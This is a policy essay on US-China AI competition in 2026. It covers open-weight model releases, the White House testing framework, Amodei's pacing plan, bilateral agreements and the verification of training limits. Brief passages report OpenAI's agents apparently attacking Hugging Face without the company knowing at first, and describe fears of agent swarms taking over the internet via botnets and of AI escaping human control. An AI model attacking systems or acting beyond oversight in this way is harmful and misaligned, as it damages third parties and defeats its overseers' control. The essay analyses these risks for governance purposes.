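The strongest practical reply is that most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 rely on a host, which can block requests and ban customers. This helps with casual misuse, but a determined criminal can look for a careless host or rent servers and run a model privately. GLM-5.2, for example, would fit on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The eWeek article *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organizations running the model themselves have to provide their own access controls and monitoring.

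Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading. He is probably right about a ban on American open models, because Chinese ones would remain. But restricting a model can be worthwhile even if it only delays the spread of its capabilities. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview delayed wide access to its capabilities by more than four months.

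### The White House exemption

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that the White House would leave Chinese open-weight models out of its new safety-testing program. Fung attributes the news to Bloomberg in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. The reports were accurate but could mislead, because the program leaves out all open models, including American ones.

In June, Trump signed an order calling for a way to test advanced models before release. On August 4, officials showed AI companies the resulting framework, which covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the voluntary framework, the government gets 30 days to review a model, during which the developer limits its own employees' access. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so these details come from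 unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials also said they might add open models later.

The exemption means that open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, are not reviewed. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion column, defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models need different checks. That may be true, but it is a reason to design a check for open models, which the framework lacks. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complains that a voluntary program for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to TechCentral.ie.

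Including Chinese models might have changed little, since a Chinese laboratory could decline. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." The government has considered other measures, including putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and making American hosts liable for security breaches.

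American officials can also test Chinese models outside the framework. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could warn people about the model but had no power to delay its release.

### Xi's speech and China's choice

China's government could stop its companies from publishing model weights, but it hadn't done so by late November 2026. On July 17, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not a solo performance by one country, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He also called on countries to encourage "open source and openness". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open models whatever the risk.

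In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026) thinks Xi's speech has been misread. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second called for awareness of risk and for secure, controllable AI, and he ended by asking for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates to China's 2017 AI plan, before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

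He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials didn't consider those models unacceptably dangerous. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. A threat to China's own computer networks is more likely to change their minds. GLM-5.3 can exploit flaws in software that people use everywhere, including in China.

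Events since Webster wrote in August offer some support for this. The strongest evidence is the export ban that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October, which could extend to "world-leading" models. Zhipu's two-week delay and the weaker hacking abilities of new models from Moonshot and Tencent also suggest growing caution, though the companies may have acted without orders. Alibaba's closed flagship is weaker evidence because the motive may be commercial.

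Companies still have commercial reasons to release models openly, though, and Tencent published a new model in November, after the ministry proposed its rules. The effect of the rules depends largely on how the ministry defines "world-leading". A narrow definition might affect only a few flagship models, while a broad one could end the release of the models American companies most want to download.

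## Whether either country can slow down without the other

The United States could slow down alone, but China would probably catch up after about half a year. China is behind overall, so slowing down alone would leave it further behind. A longer slowdown would need both countries. Each could hold back informally while watching the other, or they could sign an agreement and have inspectors check compliance. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had not announced any limit on AI development.

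### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed while China continues as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 14 months. In that time American laboratories do work that would normally take seven months, so they gain seven months for safety. If they stop completely, the lead runs out after seven months, and they again gain seven. A country can't gain more time than its lead, however sharply it slows down, unless its rival slows down too.

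Chinese laboratories might well slow down if they depend on copying American models, and the United States would then gain more than seven months. But an American government would want to keep some of its lead. If it insisted on staying three months ahead, it could give up only four months of a seven-month lead.

It is also unclear which lead the government should measure. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that one country can have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. A slowdown based on a general index could be safe for software but too long for military robots.

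American companies as a group lead China, but a single laboratory may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that none of them can risk slowing down alone. The laboratories' pauses in August and September lasted only weeks. They could use the national lead to slow down only if they did so together.

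### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this kind of coordination on September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

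Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. They check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
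3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with proper checks on whether everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Banks already work with government supervisors in their offices, which Amodei cites as a precedent.

Amodei's plan treats China as both a necessary partner and a danger. He says democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because a Chinese lead would let Beijing "militarily dominate democracies". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

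Timing is a problem for this plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about half a year. The rest of that time would have to come from China's cooperation or from a longer lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei believes tighter controls could widen the lead over the next three to five years. If his warning about the next six to 12 months is right, much of that extra lead would come too late.

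Kumari also describes the agreements with China that Amodei thinks are possible. The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for the worst risks, set up a global standards body or limit how fast AI can improve itself. A broad slowdown would be hardest, because a country that cheated could gain so much. He thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give anyone an overwhelming military advantage.

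In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, slower frontier development and speed limits that would prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its successors by itself. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

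On a harsher reading, Anthropic is taking part in the race it wants to slow. Amodei accepts that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", but thinks a leader can pull its rivals toward better safety practices. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post by thezvi, replies that this influence isn't worth the acceleration if even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

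### The White House Accord

Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump and the heads of six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the accord on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported.

The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it. An auditor could find that a laboratory had broken its own rules, but the accord doesn't limit how powerful a model the laboratory may build or how quickly. The accord could still be useful in later talks with China, because Washington can't credibly promise that American laboratories will slow down unless someone can check what they are doing.

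### The employees' letter

Employees of the leading laboratories had made a more modest request in a July 28 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the first day. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026) and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress (Fortune, 2026). They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They were mainly concerned with automated AI research.

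According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no company or country can slow things down alone. Their request doesn't mention China or chip controls, which makes it easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's essay. But it leaves out the hard part, which is when the tools should be used and who would decide.

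In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to fill that gap, though they aren't sure a slowdown would do more good than harm. They suggest setting thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. That would be cheaper than leaving its chips idle. They also want the United States to extend its lead, to gain time and to have more leverage in negotiations.

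### Why Beijing and Washington object

Beijing has publicly objected mostly to the terms of Amodei's proposed slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to hold back China's AI.

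Another state newspaper, China Daily, wrote that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". But it supported talks with the United States on risks that neither country could manage alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI could escape human control. These statements suggest that Beijing takes some of the same dangers seriously, though they don't commit China to slowing down.

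A slowdown that left chip controls in place would make the American lead more secure, so China has an understandable reason to resist one. But an unequal agreement could still be better for China than a race. In the earlier worked game, a country with a 10 percent chance of winning gets 0.28 from a safe agreement that preserves those odds and about 0.20 from a race with a 30 percent risk of disaster. China would accept such an agreement only if it believed in the danger and trusted that the United States was holding back.

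On September 14, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS. That risk is a serious objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker objection to a slowdown that China joined or that used only part of the American lead.

*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that Amodei's language makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but the study didn't test political leaders. Amodei's essay didn't stop the governments from meeting, since Xi came to Washington less than two weeks later and agreed to talks on AI.

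### What the two governments have agreed

The current talks date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a government dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Before the September session, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, said nobody should expect a treaty. It urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development.

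The September summit produced the firmest commitments. Both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

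In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China published an account of the meeting, but the White House had not yet done so. The best-known results therefore come from American officials' later remarks. Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create some common safety mechanisms, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

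| Date (2026) | Result | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Which incidents to report |
| September 26 | Regular talks on AI | Both governments | What the talks should produce |
| November 10 | Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation | Which methods, and when |
| November 19 | AI should always stay under human control | Chinese account of what Xi said | What counts as control |
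| November 20 | Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent's television interview | What counts as major, and who checks |
| November 20 | Common safety mechanisms | Trump's press conference | What the mechanisms are |

None of these results limits the size of a training run, the number of chips a country may use, the abilities of a model or the publication of its weights, and none lets one country inspect the other's laboratories. The military agreement, if Bessent described it accurately, restricts how armed forces use AI. Both countries could therefore keep every promise in the table and develop AI as fast as before. Bessent said that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the military agreement, and he still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

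The military promise has a precedent from November 2024, when the two governments agreed not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). Such a promise is relatively easy to make because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. A promise to train weaker models would be much harder because each country would have to give up something it wants.

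Relations may also worsen before the talks produce anything. The United States tightened its chip rules the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan of the consulting firm Hutong Research told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips had probably made AI safety talks less likely, because China no longer knew whom to talk to in Washington.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. In late November, the decisions left for that meeting seemed to be about trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a truce that runs until January 10, 2027, according to CNA and a Reuters report on AsiaOne.

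### Slowing down by example

The two countries could also slow down without a treaty. One would announce a limited step, such as a three-month delay in its largest training run, and take another only if the other country did something similar. Each step would be small enough that a country could back out if its rival cheated.

Nuclear testing offers a rough precedent for a mutual slowdown. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Each government could hold back partly because it expected to detect a large explosion by the others. The United States quickly learned of the new Soviet tests and resumed its own the same month.

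A training run, unlike a nuclear test, produces no explosion that other countries can detect. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but a laboratory could delay the release and keep training in secret. Announcements aren't much better evidence, because a company can say it has paused one project while moving its chips to another. The incident channel could help if governments used it honestly, but they would use it to report accidents rather than ordinary progress.

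A government can't warn a rival about an accident that nobody has noticed yet, and the company responsible may not know about it at first. OpenAI's incident report says the company found on July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

Embedded evaluators would be a better signal. If they worked inside every large American laboratory and published what they found, Beijing would have more than the companies' word that development had slowed. But Beijing would have to trust evaluators who were mostly American, and Washington would want equally reliable reports from inside Chinese laboratories.

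### What inspectors could detect

A formal agreement could cover chips, data centers or training runs. Inspectors can check the first two more easily, but the third matters most.

To limit chips, the two countries would need to agree on how many each has. Public estimates differ widely. The Korea Times gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 16 to one. The estimates may count rented or older chips differently. Sales records would help, but even honest records would omit smuggled chips, and American suppliers wouldn't have records of chips that China makes itself.

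Neither country could easily build a large data center in secret. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes use. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

A smaller project would be harder to spot. The servers that Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia in 2025 would have held about 2,400 chips, at the usual eight per server. Those would need little more than 3 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial area. With 2,400 chips like the ones it used, DeepSeek could have finished V3's final training run in about seven weeks. V3 dates from 2024, and a new frontier model would take far more computing power, but an inspector who looked only for huge buildings could miss a training run of V3's size.

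Even when inspectors find a data center, they can't tell from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do either. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, since the model has to attempt each task many times. Power use alone might not distinguish this kind of training from running a busy chatbot.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights being trained, and laboratories would keep records of how they had trained each model. Inspectors could then compare the two, while others tracked chip sales to prevent anyone from stockpiling chips secretly. The method would work only if a government couldn't tamper with its own chips, which would be hard to guarantee, especially as China replaces American chips with its own.

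The research that worries the letter's signatories would be harder still to check. An AI agent that designs a better training method may need only ordinary code and a series of small experiments. Someone working inside the laboratory might notice, which is the main advantage of embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that these evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". But a Chinese inspector with that access to Anthropic, or an American inspector with it at DeepSeek, could also learn the company's most valuable secrets.

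The countries would also have to agree on what to look for. According to The Korea Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, so a company could be below the threshold on one test and well above it on another.

### Whether to slow down before the tools exist

The Korea Times article argues for slowing down first and using the time to build verification tools. Fist and colleagues would start developing the tools now and slow down only if AI research crossed a dangerous threshold. Slowing down first makes sense if the danger is months away, but it requires countries to trust each other before they can check compliance. Waiting for the threshold avoids a slowdown that may prove unnecessary, though the tools might not be ready in time.

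As a compromise, the United States could use its lead to slow down for a few months without any promise from China, and work on verification during that time. It would need a plan for when the time ran out, because ending the pause with no lead and no agreement would weaken its negotiating position.

The Toda Peace Institute doubts that democracies should design the system first and invite others later. It wants a United Nations process that draws on arms control experience, and an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. More countries might accept rules made this way, but the United States refuses to regulate AI through international bodies, so a narrow agreement with China looks more achievable for now.

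Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make commitments that they couldn't break. An agreement meant to delay AGI couldn't rely on either, because both require AGI to exist already.

### How published weights complicate an agreement

An agreement between governments would have to deal with models that anyone can already download. Inspectors could watch the laboratory that trained Kimi K3, but they couldn't find every copy of its weights or know what each owner was doing with them.

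Published weights also make secret work cheaper, because the most expensive part of training is already done. DeepSeek says that turning V3 into R1 cost about 5 percent as much as V3's final training run. The 2,400 chips in Malaysia could have done that work in about two and a half days. Improving a much larger model such as Kimi K3 would take longer, but a rule that counted only training from scratch could still miss some of the most important improvements.

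The governments could still agree to stop laboratories from publishing new models above a certain level of ability. That would be easier to check than a limit on training, because anyone can see a public release. It would also prevent secret projects from starting with better published models, though it wouldn't affect what laboratories built and kept private.

China would give up more under such a rule, because its laboratories depend more on open releases to attract users abroad. It might want something in return, such as access to chips, which Washington is trying to restrict. The rule would also make it harder to verify what Chinese laboratories can do, because American testers can examine China's best models without permission only as long as China publishes them.
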